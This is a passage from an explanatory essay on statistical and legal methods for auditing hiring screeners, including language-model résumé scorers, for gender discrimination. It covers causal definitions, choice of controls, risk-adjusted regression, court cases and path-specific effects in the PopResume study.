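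The choice depends partly on responsibility. The statisticians James Greiner and Donald Rubin, whose approach Gaebler and colleagues build on, wrote that much depends on a willingness to "exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events", as Kohler-Hausmann reports. Exonerating the decider seems reasonable for a screening vendor that had nothing to do with an applicant's last job, but it is much less reasonable for an employer that screens its own staff for promotion using job titles it gave them.

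### Can gender be a cause?

So far, we have assumed that it makes sense to ask how a screener would treat the same candidate if she were a man. Many statisticians have doubted this because they hold that something can be a cause only if an experimenter could in theory change it, and nobody can change an applicant's gender on the day she applies and leave the rest of her life as it was. Greiner and Rubin's answer was to study the effect of what the recruiter believes about the applicant's gender, which an experimenter can change, for example by changing the name on the application.

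Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar and sociologist, thinks this misses the real difficulty. She imagines a man and a woman who apply for jobs with identical résumés, wearing identical skirts. They differ in more than sex, because a skirt on a man means something different from a skirt on a woman. Whether rejecting the man is discriminatory depends on what employers may fairly expect people to wear, and the experiment can't settle that.

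Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, apply the objection to causal diagrams. An arrow from sex to choice of department implies that the two are separate, and that a researcher could change the link between them without changing what either one is. They call this assumption modularity and think it is false. They compare sex to religion. It would be odd to estimate the effect of being Catholic while holding constant belief in the resurrection and attendance at Mass, because these are part of what Catholicism is. Similarly, they argue, the fact that more men than women apply to mathematics departments is part of what it means in our society to be a man or a woman.

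An analyst who holds department constant at Berkeley is asking how the university would treat women if women and men applied to the same departments. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that being a woman would mean something different in such a world, so we may learn little from the answer about whether admissions were fair in this one. They add that sex discrimination is a special concern, unlike discrimination by earlobe shape, because sex is tied to so many other differences in people's lives. Controls like this one remove those differences from the comparison.

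The objection is a good reason not to describe an adjusted gap as the effect of gender alone, but it doesn't show that the raw gap is the right measure. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that acting on a feature closely tied to sex is not always wrong, and that deciding when it is wrong requires a separate moral theory. They want researchers to diagram what makes up a category such as sex, but they don't offer a statistic that an auditor could calculate from such a diagram.

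Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) argue in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* that varying only the perception of gender doesn't help, using the study by Gaebler and colleagues as their example. On their account, a prosecutor who learns a person's race also reads the rest of the file differently. If two people, one Black and one white, were arrested in the same poor and largely Black neighborhood, the prosecutor would expect that location for one and be surprised by it for the other. Matching the files on location therefore makes the two people differ in how expected their location is. In hiring, a recruiter might take a two-year gap in a woman's CV for parental leave and the same gap in a man's for unemployment.

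They think experiments with matched applications can show discrimination, but only when combined with the moral premise that employers ought to treat people with those particular records alike. Most people accept this premise for two identical CVs, but it is more contestable when an auditor has matched women and men on, say, unbroken full-time employment.

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* that race and gender can be causes even if they are partly made up of social facts. They give the example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a crimson object, it does so because the object is crimson and also because the object is red. Putting both variables in one causal diagram creates a problem, because nobody can change an object from red to blue without also changing its shade. They therefore use two diagrams, one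 with the broad category and one with the details that make it up, and state which details correspond to which category. Changing a person's gender then means changing some of those details.

For this to work, different ways of making the change must have roughly the same effect on the outcome. The bird meets this condition if it responds to every shade of red alike, but a hiring system may not meet it. For example, changing only the name might move the callback rate by one percentage point, while changing both the name and the pattern of past jobs might move it by ten. There would then be no single effect of gender, and the auditor would have to say which change the audit is about and why. Mossé and colleagues accept that this choice requires a moral judgment, which brings them fairly close to their opponents in practice.

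Courts also rely on this kind of comparison. In a 2020 decision on sex discrimination at work, quoted by Mossé and colleagues, the US Supreme Court described a test that changes one fact, such as the employee's sex, to see whether the employer would still have acted as it did. An auditor can submit the same application under two names and compare the results without settling what gender is. The dispute is about whether the difference should be called the effect of gender, and whether it captures everything that should count as discrimination.

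### A model that is never told gender

Varying perceived gender works when a recruiter or language model is given applicants' names. It is less useful if the employer has removed names and every other explicit mention of gender. The auditor then has nothing to change, so Y(woman) and Y(man) are the same for every applicant and the second-stage effect is zero by definition.

An auditor might look for indirect signals instead, but these are often qualifications as well. For example, a screener might reject everyone who attended a women's college. If the auditor treats the college as part of the applicant's education, they hold it constant and the second-stage effect is zero, but if they treat it as a signal of gender, they vary it and the effect may be large, even though the model's rule is the same. So Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's question about where gender stops and the rest of the record begins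 arises even when no human recruiter perceives anything.

*Testing discrimination in practice* describes a way around the problem for human decisions. If several academic journals stop telling reviewers who wrote each paper, a researcher can check whether the share of published papers by women rises. The researcher is studying a change of procedure, and uses gender only to group the authors afterward. The researcher doesn't need to know whether the reviewers had been responding to gender itself or to something that goes with it, or to imagine the same author as a man.

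This is easier to do with software than with journals. A journal may change its editor at the same time as its review policy, or start to attract different papers. An auditor can run two versions of a model on the same stored applications, so nothing else changes. In the earlier example of a screener that rejected anyone with a long career break, 70% of the women and 90% of the men with sufficient experience got through. All of them would have got through without the rule about breaks, so the rule lowers the women's selection rate by 30 percentage points and the men's by 10.

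These figures measure the effect of a rule on women and on men, not the effect of being a woman, so they don't depend on what gender is. But they do depend on what the employer would do instead of using the rule. An employer with too few places for everyone would have to replace the rule about breaks with another, such as a higher minimum for years of experience, which might exclude many of the same women.

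## Which characteristics may an auditor adjust for?

An auditor can hold career breaks constant because they happened before the candidate applied. But a screener may mark people down for breaks that have no bearing on the job, so the auditor also needs a rule for deciding which characteristics are good reasons for a decision. The best-known rule comes from Ian Ayres, a law professor at Yale. Under his rule, a test of whether a practice does unjustified harm to a group should adjust only for characteristics that could justify the gap.

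### Included-variable bias

US law distinguishes two kinds of employment discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their gender, race or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a practice that applies to everyone but puts one group at a disadvantage without good reason, whatever the employer intended.

The Supreme Court established the idea of disparate impact in Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971). Duke Power had required a high school diploma for promotion since 1955, which drastically reduced the number of eligible Black employees (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2019, *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*). The Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance and ruled the requirement illegal.

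If a researcher had compared the company's Black and white employees with the same education, the gap would have shrunk or disappeared, because the comparison holds constant what caused it. Ayres calls this error included-variable bias. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues use a simple model of the case in *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*. Only employees with a diploma can get promoted, and their chance of promotion rises with experience from 0 to 1, averaging one half. If 70% of white and 30% of Black employees have a diploma, and both groups have the same spread of experience, the company promotes 35% of white and 15% of Black employees. A researcher who holds only experience constant finds the full gap of 20 percentage points, but the gap disappears if the researcher also holds the diploma constant.

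The same thing can happen in hiring. Suppose a screener shortlists 40% of applicants without a career break and 20% of those with one, and that 10% of the men and 40% of the women have had a break. It then shortlists 38% of the men (0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 20) and 32% of the women (0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 20). Holding breaks constant removes the six-point gap. But if breaks don't predict how well people do the job, they can't justify the gap under Ayres's rule, so the auditor should leave them out of the controls and report all six points.

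Some controls fail Ayres's test less obviously. *Ayres uncovers hidden bias in racial stats*, by Hutchins, describes Ayres's reanalysis of traffic stops by the Los Angeles police. The department's analysts had controlled for characteristics of the officer, such as age, sex and past complaints. These may influence what happens at a stop, but they don't justify treating Hispanic drivers worse. With these controls, officers were estimated to ask Hispanic drivers for permission to search about 4% more often. When Ayres dropped them, the estimate rose to about 16%. (The new figures for searches and arrests appear to be swapped in the article.) An audit of hiring could make the same mistake by controlling for which recruiter read the application. If the strictest recruiter reads most of the women's applications, this control hides the resulting disadvantage to women.

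Leaving out relevant characteristics can also mislead an auditor, a problem called omitted-variable bias. In the earlier forklift example, an auditor without data on applicants' forklift experience could mistake a reasonable preference for discrimination. Jung and colleagues call this bias "the rule rather than the exception", because researchers can rarely measure everything relevant to a decision.

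Many characteristics are partly justified. An employer might show that people returning from a career break need some retraining, but not enough to justify halving their chances. Ayres suggests including such a characteristic as a control but capping its coefficient, which limits how much of the gap it may explain. In the career-break example, a break lowers the chance of selection by 20 percentage points, and breaks are 30 percentage points more common among women, which gives the gap of 0.3 × 20 = 6 points. If retraining costs justify a penalty of only 5 points, they explain 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points of the gap and leave 4.5 unexplained.

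Jung and colleagues say that specific caps are hard to determine and defend in practice. Ayres's own example, according to Hutchins, is car loans to people who don't document their income. Financial experts can estimate the extra cost of such loans, and the markup associated with them was more than three times a reasonable estimate. Few employers could make a comparable estimate for a career break.

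### The objection from economists

Robert Bornholz and the economist James Heckman criticized Ayres's program in a paper about kidney transplants. The US transplant system gave patients priority based partly on antigen matching, which is how closely the donor's and patient's tissue types agree. Well-matched kidneys tend to last longer, but white patients found them more often, partly because relatively few donors were Black. Ayres argued that new drugs had made matching less important, and he wanted to leave it out of the controls except for near-complete matches.

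In *Measuring Disparate Impacts and Extending Disparate Impact Doctrine to Organ Transplantation*, Bornholz and Heckman (2004) argue that if a researcher leaves every variable that might explain a gap out of the analysis, race is the only explanation left. The result measures a disparity but can't show whether it is justified. In their view, the legal standard in employment is productivity, so variables that measure productivity belong in tests of disparate impact as well as disparate treatment.

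They also warn against dismissing a variable too quickly. Ayres had used a diploma as an example of something that shouldn't count when choosing transplant patients. They reply that patients have to follow complicated instructions after surgery, and more educated patients may manage this better. A diploma might therefore stand in for something doctors legitimately consider, even if no doctor ever asks about diplomas.

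Their criticism applies to some of Ayres's proposals more than others. By their own account, he sometimes proposes dropping only the factors under test, sometimes every nonracial factor, and sometimes keeping those that reflect a valid justification. They are right that an audit that drops every nonracial factor measures only a disparity. But an auditor who keeps the factors that could justify a gap would keep genuine measures of productivity, which is mostly what they ask for.

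The remaining disagreement is about values. Ayres would consider asking employers to give up a little of their legitimate interests to reduce a disparity. Bornholz and Heckman answer that the law doesn't require this. They would let firms use the most profitable selection method, since competition should eventually replace firms that choose badly. That argument is less reassuring when applied to a screener, because employers seldom learn how the people they rejected would have done.

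The economist Gary Becker proposed a test that avoids choosing controls by comparing how well the women and men an employer hires perform. If the women perform better, the employer may have set them a higher bar. Jung and colleagues explain the flaw in this test with an example about loans, which can be adapted to hiring. Suppose men have either a 95% or a 50% chance of doing a job well, women have either a 99% or a 50% chance, and the employer hires everyone above 90%. The bar is the same, but 99% of the women hired succeed and only 95% of the men. Becker's test needs the success rates of people who barely cleared the bar, and average success rates don't reveal those.

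### Comparing candidates of equal expected performance

Jung and colleagues propose a method, called risk-adjusted regression, that lets each characteristic count only as far as it predicts what the decision-maker is trying to achieve. They developed it for decisions about risk, such as loans. For hiring, it would go as follows:

1. Using records of people the employer hired, fit a model that predicts how likely a person is to do the job well from everything known before the decision. Apply the model to every candidate, including those the employer rejected.
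2. Compare the selection rates of women and men with the same predicted performance, holding nothing else constant.
3. Calculate how far the result could change if the predictions miss something important.

Let V be a candidate's predicted chance of doing the job well, and let G be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. In the second step, the auditor fits

log odds of selection = θG + g(V)

The odds are the chance of selection divided by the chance of rejection. The function g lets the odds rise with V in whatever pattern fits the data, including a sharp jump at a cutoff. If θ is zero, women and men with equal predictions have equal odds, and if θ is negative, the women's odds are lower.

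In the career-break example, a good model would give breaks no weight because they don't predict performance, so each level of V would include people with and without breaks. If 10% of the men and 40% of the women at every level have had a break, the screener shortlists 38% of the men and 32% of the women at every level, and the auditor finds the full six-point gap.

Suppose breaks predict slightly weaker performance, so that someone with a break and a high test score has the same V as someone with no break and a lower score. The method compares these two people directly. If the screener shortlists only 20% of people like the first and 40% of people like the second, it is penalizing breaks by more than the difference in performance they predict, and women at this level of V will again do worse. The auditor gets the benefit of Ayres's cap without having to pick a number.

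This works only if the records contain enough other information. If they showed only breaks, and breaks predicted even a slight drop in performance, everyone with the same V would have the same history of breaks. The adjusted gap would then be zero however harsh the penalty for breaks, unless the auditor grouped people whose predictions were nearly equal.

Whether to use gender itself in the first step is an awkward question. Jung and colleagues include protected characteristics because leaving them out can distort the predictions. They note that women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a model without gender overestimates women's risk. Employers may be much less comfortable with a model that predicts different performance for a woman and a man with identical résumés. An auditor can run the comparison with and without gender, as Jung and colleagues later did with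 race.

### An application to police frisks

The researchers tested the method on 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York City police between 2008 and 2011. They studied the officer's decision to frisk a person, or pat down their outer clothing. Frisks suit the method because they have one clear purpose, to find weapons, and officers record whether they found any.

Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The odds of a frisk were about 1.7 times as high for Black and Hispanic people as for white people. Controlling for everything recorded before the frisk lowered this ratio to about 1.2, while comparing people with the same predicted chance of carrying a weapon raised it to about 2.

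It rose above the raw figure because the white people whom officers stopped were more likely to be armed. Their average chance of carrying a weapon, as estimated by the model, was 2.7%, compared with 1.5% for Black people and 1.7% for Hispanic people. The regression with all the controls gave the lowest figure because it also held constant factors such as "furtive movements", which officers recorded more often for some groups but which predicted weapons poorly.

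Police may have reasons to frisk more in some places than in others, so the researchers also controlled for precinct and type of location. The ratio for Hispanic people fell from 1.9 to 1.6, while that for Black people stayed at 2.0. The researchers caution that each extra control of this kind can bring back included-variable bias. The same problem would arise if an employer wanted to weigh something besides performance, such as the cost of relocating a candidate.

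In the third step, the researchers assumed that an unrecorded factor, such as a suspicious answer to an officer's question, tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. Even then, Black and Hispanic people had higher odds of being frisked than equally risky white people. To check that this assumption was demanding enough, they deleted 20 important variables from simulated data and found that their range still included the true answer.

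In later work, they examine how large the average prediction error would have to be to change the result. An average error of 0.7 percentage points, compared with an overall weapon rate of 1.7%, might be enough to reverse the gap in the precincts with the highest share of non-white stops, but the citywide result is more robust.

Another of their simulations is relevant to screeners that never receive gender. In it, race played no part in the decision to frisk, and a regression with all the controls found almost no gap, as it should for any system that ignores race. Yet at equal risk, Black people had 1.6 times and Hispanic people 1.7 times the odds of a frisk, because the simulated officers relied on features that had little to do with weapons. An auditor could find the same kind of flaw in a gender-blind screener this way, but not by comparing candidates with identical inputs.

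A single ratio can still hide a mixed pattern. In the real data, officers frisked Hispanic people more often than Black people at low risk, but less often at high risk. If a screener favored men among average candidates and women among the strongest, the overall result would depend on how the auditor averaged across these levels.

### Testing the inputs

Risk-adjusted regression examines a system's decisions, while the input accountability test examines each piece of information the system uses. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues propose the test in *Algorithmic Accountability* and base it on another Supreme Court case, Dothard v. Rawlinson (1977). A prison system wanted guards who were strong enough for the job, but instead of measuring strength, it set a minimum height and weight, which excluded many women. The Court accepted that strength could be a legitimate requirement but rejected height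 and weight as a way of judging it.

The test begins with the target, which is the quality the employer is looking for. The target must be something that can legitimately justify different outcomes for women and men. The auditor then splits each input into a part that the target explains and a part that it doesn't:

height = α × strength + ε

Here α is the average relationship between strength and height, and ε is the rest of a person's height. If ε is unrelated to gender, the employer may use height. If men are taller than equally strong women, ε is related to gender, and height fails the test even though it helps to predict strength.

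In the career-break example, performance explains none of the variation in breaks, so all of it is in the residual, ε. Breaks are four times as common among women, so the screener is not allowed to use them. The screener fails under both the input accountability test and risk-adjusted regression, but the two methods can disagree about an input that helps predict performance.

Suppose a skills test is equally informative about women and men. In both groups, 80% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers can do the job well. The men have had more training, so more of them score high. The screener shortlists everyone with a high score.

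| Score | Men | Able men | Women | Able women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (shortlisted) | 600 | 480 | 400 | 320 |
| Low (rejected) | 400 | 80 | 600 | 120 |
| All | 1,000 | 560 | 1,000 | 440 |

Women and men with the same skills test score are equally likely to be able to do the job and get the same decision, so risk-adjusted regression shows no gap. But the screener shortlists 86% of able men and 73% of able women. The skills test fails the input accountability test because men score higher than women of equal ability.

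An able woman who missed the shortlist has a real complaint, since an able man was more likely to get through. But the employer can't see who is able, and has treated everyone with the same score alike. Jung and colleagues object to measures that compare people by how they would actually turn out, for much the same reason that they object to Becker's test: the results depend on how ability is distributed in each group as well as on how the decision-maker treats people. When women and men differ in average ability, almost any imperfect test will shortlist able women and able men at different rates.

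Bartlett and colleagues' example of an acceptable input has the same difficulty. Six men and six women apply to be prison guards, and the prison measures their muscle mass. Bartlett and colleagues call the measurement unbiased because it wrongly rejects one strong applicant and wrongly accepts one weak applicant of each sex. But four of the men and only two of the women are strong enough for the job, so the measurement rejects a quarter of the qualified men and half of the qualified women.

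The input accountability test has an advantage when an employer defends a tool only by showing that it predicts something. Bartlett and colleagues point out that a lender could use the same defense for refusing loans to a whole minority neighborhood if the average borrower there were even slightly riskier. That policy would penalize residents who would repay their loans.

They also insist that employers set the target at the level the job requires. If guards regularly lift 40 pounds, a test that requires them to lift 70 will predict who can do the job but exclude many women who could. In Murphy v. Derwinski (1993), the US Veterans Administration required its Catholic hospital chaplains to be ordained priests, which ruled out all women. A federal appeals court held that the church's endorsement was enough, because most of a chaplain's work didn't require ordination. A similar problem could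 arise with a screener that looks for ten years of experience in a job that people learn in three.

### When performance data are incomplete or biased

All these methods depend on knowing who would do the job well. *Using Machine Bias to Measure Human Bias*, a 2024 paper, notes that organizations usually can't check decisions for mistakes that fall more heavily on one group, because they seldom have a reliable record of the correct decisions. An employer observes performance only for the people it hires, and often its only measure is a supervisor's opinion.

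To estimate how rejected people would have performed, Jung and colleagues assume ignorability, which means that among people with the same recorded characteristics, those selected and those rejected would do equally well on average. This assumption fails if recruiters noticed something relevant that nobody wrote down.

Suppose 100 women and 100 men have the same résumé, and half of each group would do the job well. Recruiters hired 50 of the men without looking closely, and 25 did well. They hired 25 of the women after careful interviews, and 20 did well. A model trained on these hires that uses gender will give women with this résumé an 80% chance of doing well and men 50%, although the true figure for applicants is 50% for both. The auditor will then compare these women with men who have stronger résumés, and will probably find a bias against women that the screener doesn't have. Leaving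 gender out of the model solves the problem here, because women and men with this résumé then get the same prediction. But it would do harm if gender did help to predict performance.

The input accountability test has a similar problem. Bartlett and colleagues suggest that the prison estimate the link between height and strength from its existing guards. But if the prison has been enforcing its height rule, it employs no short guards, so it can't learn from its guards how strong short applicants are.

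An employer can get better data by occasionally selecting people it would normally reject. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* describes a field experiment at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company had trained an algorithm to predict which candidates would pass its interviews, and during the experiment the algorithm randomly overrode the choices of experienced human screeners. These overrides can show how candidates do when the screeners would have rejected them. But they don't help if the interviewers are biased, because passing the interview is then a biased measure of merit. The paper's theoretical model suggests that learning from such data will more plausibly reduce bias than eliminate it.

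Biased ratings can make the gap in the career-break example disappear. Suppose people with and without breaks perform equally well, but supervisors give good ratings to 60% of those without a break and only 30% of those with one. If nothing else on file predicts the ratings, the model assigns a value of 0.6 to everyone without a break and 0.3 to everyone with one. Comparing women and men at equal value now means comparing those with the same history of breaks, so the six-point gap disappears and the employer can use the supervisors' biased ratings to justify its hiring.

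Breaks would still fail the input accountability test. Among people with good ratings, 25% of the women and 5% of the men would have had a break, so ratings don't explain the difference. But this test can also mislead if the target is badly chosen. If an employer defines good performance as staying late at the office, a record of long hours in past jobs may pass. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a health care algorithm that used the cost of patients' care to measure how sick they were. Black patients had historically incurred lower costs for the same illness, so they received worse care than equally sick white patients.

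Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, try to correct for bias in the records themselves. They treat the recorded decision as an imperfect measure of the decision the person deserved. To recover the deserved decision, they make three main assumptions:

- Women and men with the same relevant characteristics are equally likely to deserve the job.
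- Errors run only one way, so that no undeserving woman gets the job and no deserving man loses it.
- At least one characteristic helps to predict who deserves the job but has no influence on how much the decision-maker discriminates.

The second assumption is doubtful for an employer that discriminates against men in some jobs and women in others, though the paper provides ways to check how much the results depend on it. A more basic limit is that somebody has to decide which characteristics are relevant. If the auditor includes career breaks, the audit may find that women who have had them deserve fewer jobs, and the auditor won't be able to tell from the statistics whether including breaks was a mistake.

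### Tainted variables in court

US courts dealt with questionable controls long before employers automated hiring, mostly in disputes about pay and promotion. A tainted variable is a control that the employer's own discrimination may have influenced. Academic rank is the standard example. Suppose a university pays every full professor $100,000 and every associate professor $80,000, and that 60% of the men but only 30% of equally qualified women are full professors. The men earn $92,000 on average and the women $86,000. Holding rank constant removes this $6,000 gap, even though the university may have caused it by promoting women more slowly than men who were no better qualified.

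Judges have tended to ask whether the employer discriminated in awarding rank. In Ottaviani v. State University of New York at New Paltz (1989), a federal appeals court accepted rank as a control because the women who sued had not shown that the university discriminated in awarding it. In James v. Stockham Valves (1977), another appeals court criticized a company's comparison of Black and white workers' pay because it controlled for skill level and merit ratings. Skill level depended on the jobs the company had given people, and the ratings came from white supervisors who might have been biased.

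Taint depends on where a characteristic came from and Ayres's rule on whether it justifies the decision, so a characteristic can pass one test and fail the other. Duke Power didn't decide who finished high school, so the diploma wasn't tainted by the company's conduct, but it was still a poor reason to refuse a promotion. Conversely, suppose a warehouse trains mostly men to drive forklifts and then uses a screener to choose shift supervisors from its staff. Forklift experience may predict who will do well as a supervisor, so it would count in a risk-adjusted regression, but the employer decided who got that experience. An auditor who suspects taint can also audit the earlier decision, by checking whether women who asked for the training were as likely to get it as similar men.

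The leading case on missing controls is Bazemore v. Friday (1986). Black employees of North Carolina's agricultural extension service, which had kept a separate branch for Black staff until 1965, claimed that it still underpaid them. Their regressions showed that in 1974 Black employees earned $331 a year less than white employees with the same education, length of service and job title. An appeals court refused to accept the regressions as evidence because they didn't include every measurable factor that might affect pay.

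The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. In an opinion by Justice William Brennan, it held that leaving out a variable normally affects an analysis's "probativeness, not its admissibility". A judge should usually consider the regression and decide how much it proves, although some regressions may be so incomplete that they are irrelevant. In Sobel v. Yeshiva University (1988), an appeals court took this to mean that an employer who objects to a missing factor must show that including it would weaken the finding. A vendor that objects to a missing control in an audit could reasonably face the same requirement.

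Bazemore doesn't require anyone to add every possible control. The regressions in the case already held job title constant, and if the service had been slower to give Black employees better titles, the $331 figure was too low.

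## Can the effect of gender be split by causal path?

Holding job title constant, as in Bazemore, hides any loss that comes through title, while leaving title out mixes that loss with everything else. An auditor could instead report the effect of each route from gender to the outcome separately, showing, for example, how much comes through experience, how much through hours, and how much through neither. This avoids having to choose one set of controls, although somebody still has to judge whether each route is fair.

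### Natural direct and indirect effects

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper dating from 2001, gives the standard definitions. Let Y(g, M(h)) be the outcome when the screener treats an application as coming from a person of gender g, while the mediator M, such as experience, has the value it would have had if the applicant's gender were h. With men as the starting point, and E standing for the average,

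natural direct effect = E[Y(woman, M(man))] − E[Y(man, M(man))]

natural indirect effect = E[Y(man, M(woman))] − E[Y(man, M(man))]

The direct effect is how much men's selection rate would change if employers treated men's applications as though they were women's. The indirect effect is how much it would change if men had women's qualifications but employers still treated them as men.

Suppose 60% of men and 40% of women have long experience. A screener shortlists 50% of men with long experience, 40% of women with long experience, and 20% of everyone else. The table gives the shortlisting rate for each combination of treatment and experience.

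| | Men's experience | Women's experience |
|---|---|---|
| Treated as men | 38% | 32% |
| Treated as women | 32% | 28% |

The total effect is 28 − 38 = −10 percentage points. The direct and indirect effects are −6 each, and they sum to −12 rather than −10 because long experience adds 30 points for a man and only 20 for a woman. To get a sum of −10, the auditor has to make the two changes one after the other. Whichever comes first accounts for six points of the gap and the other for four. In the linear equations used earlier, experience adds the same amount for everyone, so the order makes no difference and the two effects are c and ab.

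The direct effect is also a weighted average of the gaps within strata, so splitting the effect by path still requires a choice of weights. Here the gap is −10 points at long experience and zero at short experience, and 60% of men have long experience, so the direct effect is −6 points. At Berkeley, women lead by seven points when departments are weighted by where men applied. That lead is a direct effect if nothing unmeasured links department to admission, and the path through department then lowers women's admission rate by 21 points. If departments are weighted by where women applied, the direct effect is zero and the path lowers their rate by 14 points.

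Pearl points out that an auditor could use the indirect effect to predict the gap that would remain if an employer hid gender and the screener treated everyone as it used to treat men. In the example, the women's rate would rise to 32% and the men's would stay at 38%, leaving a gap of six points, which is the indirect effect.

### Several paths

When there are several mediators, an auditor can calculate a path-specific effect. Variables take the values they would have for a woman along the chosen path, and the values they would have for a man everywhere else. With two mediators B and R that don't influence each other, the effect through B alone is

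E[Y(man, B(woman), R(man))] − E[Y(man, B(man), R(man))]

Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define discrimination as an effect of gender along a causal path that ought not to matter. Those paths depend on the job. For example, a fitness test may be a fair reason to hire fewer women as construction workers, but not as accountants.

Nabi and Shpitser also propose using the idea to build systems, by training a model so that the effect of gender along the forbidden paths stays within set limits. But Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) proved in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* that decision rules designed to meet this or other common causal definitions of fairness are almost always worse than some available alternative by the standards of everyone with a stake in the decision. In their example, a college that adopted such a rule would end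 up with fewer graduates and a less diverse class than it could have had. This is an argument against designing systems to limit path effects, but an auditor can still use those effects to find out how a system works.

### PopResume

Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, applied the method to AI models that score résumés. Many tests of such models put different names on the same résumé, which breaks the usual link between gender and work history. Yu and colleagues wanted to keep that link, so they built their résumés from population statistics:

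1. They took the gender, race, age, state and education of real people from the 2023 American Community Survey, a large government survey. All were aged 18 to 44 and employed in one of five occupations.
2. They estimated each person's years of experience with a model fitted to the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which has followed American households over time.
3. They drew first names from Social Security records to match gender and age, and surnames from census data to match race.
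4. Fixed rules turned each profile into a résumé with invented schools and employers.

This produced 60,884 résumés: 17,632 for nurses, 16,188 for schoolteachers, 13,370 for software developers, 7,784 for accountants and 5,910 for construction laborers.

The researchers divided the mediators into job-relevant qualifications (education and years of experience) and demographic proxies (name and state of residence). They call the path through the proxies "redlining", a term that *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) also uses for attributes that carry indirect discrimination.

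Qualifications and proxies may influence each other, so an auditor has no obvious order in which to change them. Suppose a model treats everyone as a man and gives an average score of 60 to candidates with women's qualifications and women's proxies. The score is 63 with men's qualifications only, 61 with men's proxies only, and 66 with both. Qualifications add three points if the auditor changes them first and five if the auditor changes them second. Proxies add one point if changed first and three if changed second. Yu and colleagues average the two orders, which here gives four points for qualifications and two for proxies, adding up to the full six-point difference.

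Four models read the résumés as text: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL2-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite read them as images, with and without an AI-generated photo of the candidate. All the models date from 2023 to 2025. Each model scored candidates from 0 to 100 on how well they suited the job. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini in points, with positive figures favoring men. An asterisk marks a 95% confidence interval that includes zero.

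| Occupation | Total | Direct | Proxies | Qualifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants | 1.18 | 2.22 | −2.63 | 1.59 |
| Construction laborers | −1.23 | 0.04* | −0.68 | −0.60 |
| Schoolteachers | −0.17 | −0.30* | −0.27* | 0.39 |
| Nurses | 0.23 | 1.89 | −1.25 | −0.41* |
| Software developers | −0.03* | −0.88 | −0.78 | 1.63 |

An auditor who looked only at the overall gap would find no gender difference among software developers, even though men gain 1.63 points through qualifications and lose about as much in other ways. In 4 of the 60 gender results, the total effect was close to zero, but the direct and indirect effects were clearly different from zero and had opposite signs.

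The effects of gender through different paths often had opposite signs, even when the total effect was not zero. Among software developers, all four text models favored men through qualifications, by 1.4 to 2.8 points, and women through proxies, by 0.7 to 2.5 points.

The total effect was under three points in every case but one. In that case, InternVL2-8B scored male construction laborers 7.16 points above female ones when it was given a photo, compared with 0.07 points above without one. Nearly all of the 7.16-point gap was a direct effect of gender. The study reports average scores, so it can't show how many women would miss a shortlist as a result.

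The "total" effect also covers only people already working in the occupation, so it leaves out any effect of gender on who becomes a software developer or a nurse. The researchers held occupation constant before separating the paths.

### A direct effect with no direct path

Yu and colleagues found a direct effect of gender or race in 49 of 80 cases without a photo. They conclude that the models inferred gender or race from other details, such as names, and used that inference. But by their own definition, an effect that passes through the name belongs to the proxy path. A model that sees only the résumé can't respond to gender once everything on the résumé is fixed, as shown earlier for screeners that never receive gender.

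How the researchers grouped the data may explain much of this. To get stable estimates, they sorted first names into male-typical, female-typical and neutral, counting a name as typical of a sex if more than 75% of the people who have it are of that sex. Men with female-typical names probably have more ambiguous names than most of the women in that group. The model can detect that difference, but the auditor's categories don't capture it, so it is counted as a direct effect. There are also few such men, so common support is poor.

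For example, in Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's text scores for accountants, the direct effect favors men by 5.25 points and the proxy effect favors women by 6.21. If both largely reflect names, their sum, about one point in favor of women, is probably more reliable than either. The finding about GPT-4o-mini and software developers is less affected by this problem, because the direct and proxy effects add up to −1.66 points, which still cancels the 1.63 points from qualifications.

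Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their method on a model with a known bias. They suggest building such a model, for example one that penalizes certain names by a set amount, and checking whether the method recovers that amount.

### Hidden causes and uncertain diagrams

With an employer's real records, the greater danger is an unmeasured common cause of the mediator and the outcome. In the earlier example of senior titles, the screener ignored both gender and title and shortlisted 30% of each sex. An auditor who treated title as the mediator and had no measure of ability would calculate a direct effect of 5.5 points in women's favor and an effect through title of 5.5 points against them. The results would look like two biases canceling out, although the screener had neither. PopResume largely avoids this problem because the researchers wrote all the text given to the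 models.

Even an experiment that assigned gender at random would not rule out hidden causes that affect both the mediator and the outcome. *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) explains that researchers usually can't assign the mediator at random too. The paper shows how to calculate how strong such a hidden cause would have to be to explain away a direct effect.

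The auditor also needs the right causal diagram. *Causal Humility* (2026) used three algorithms to try to infer one from the same census records. The resulting diagrams differed substantially, including in their paths from sex and race to salary, and one left many connections unresolved. More data may not settle such disagreements. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) gives an example of two diagrams that generate the same data but lead to different judgments about fairness.

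Some path effects cannot be estimated even when the causal diagram is right and there are no hidden causes. Suppose career breaks lower a candidate's score both directly and by reducing her experience, and the auditor objects only to the direct penalty. To isolate that penalty, the auditor would need to know how the same person would score with a woman's history of breaks but the experience she would have gained with a man's history of breaks. That score can't be observed, because nobody has both histories.

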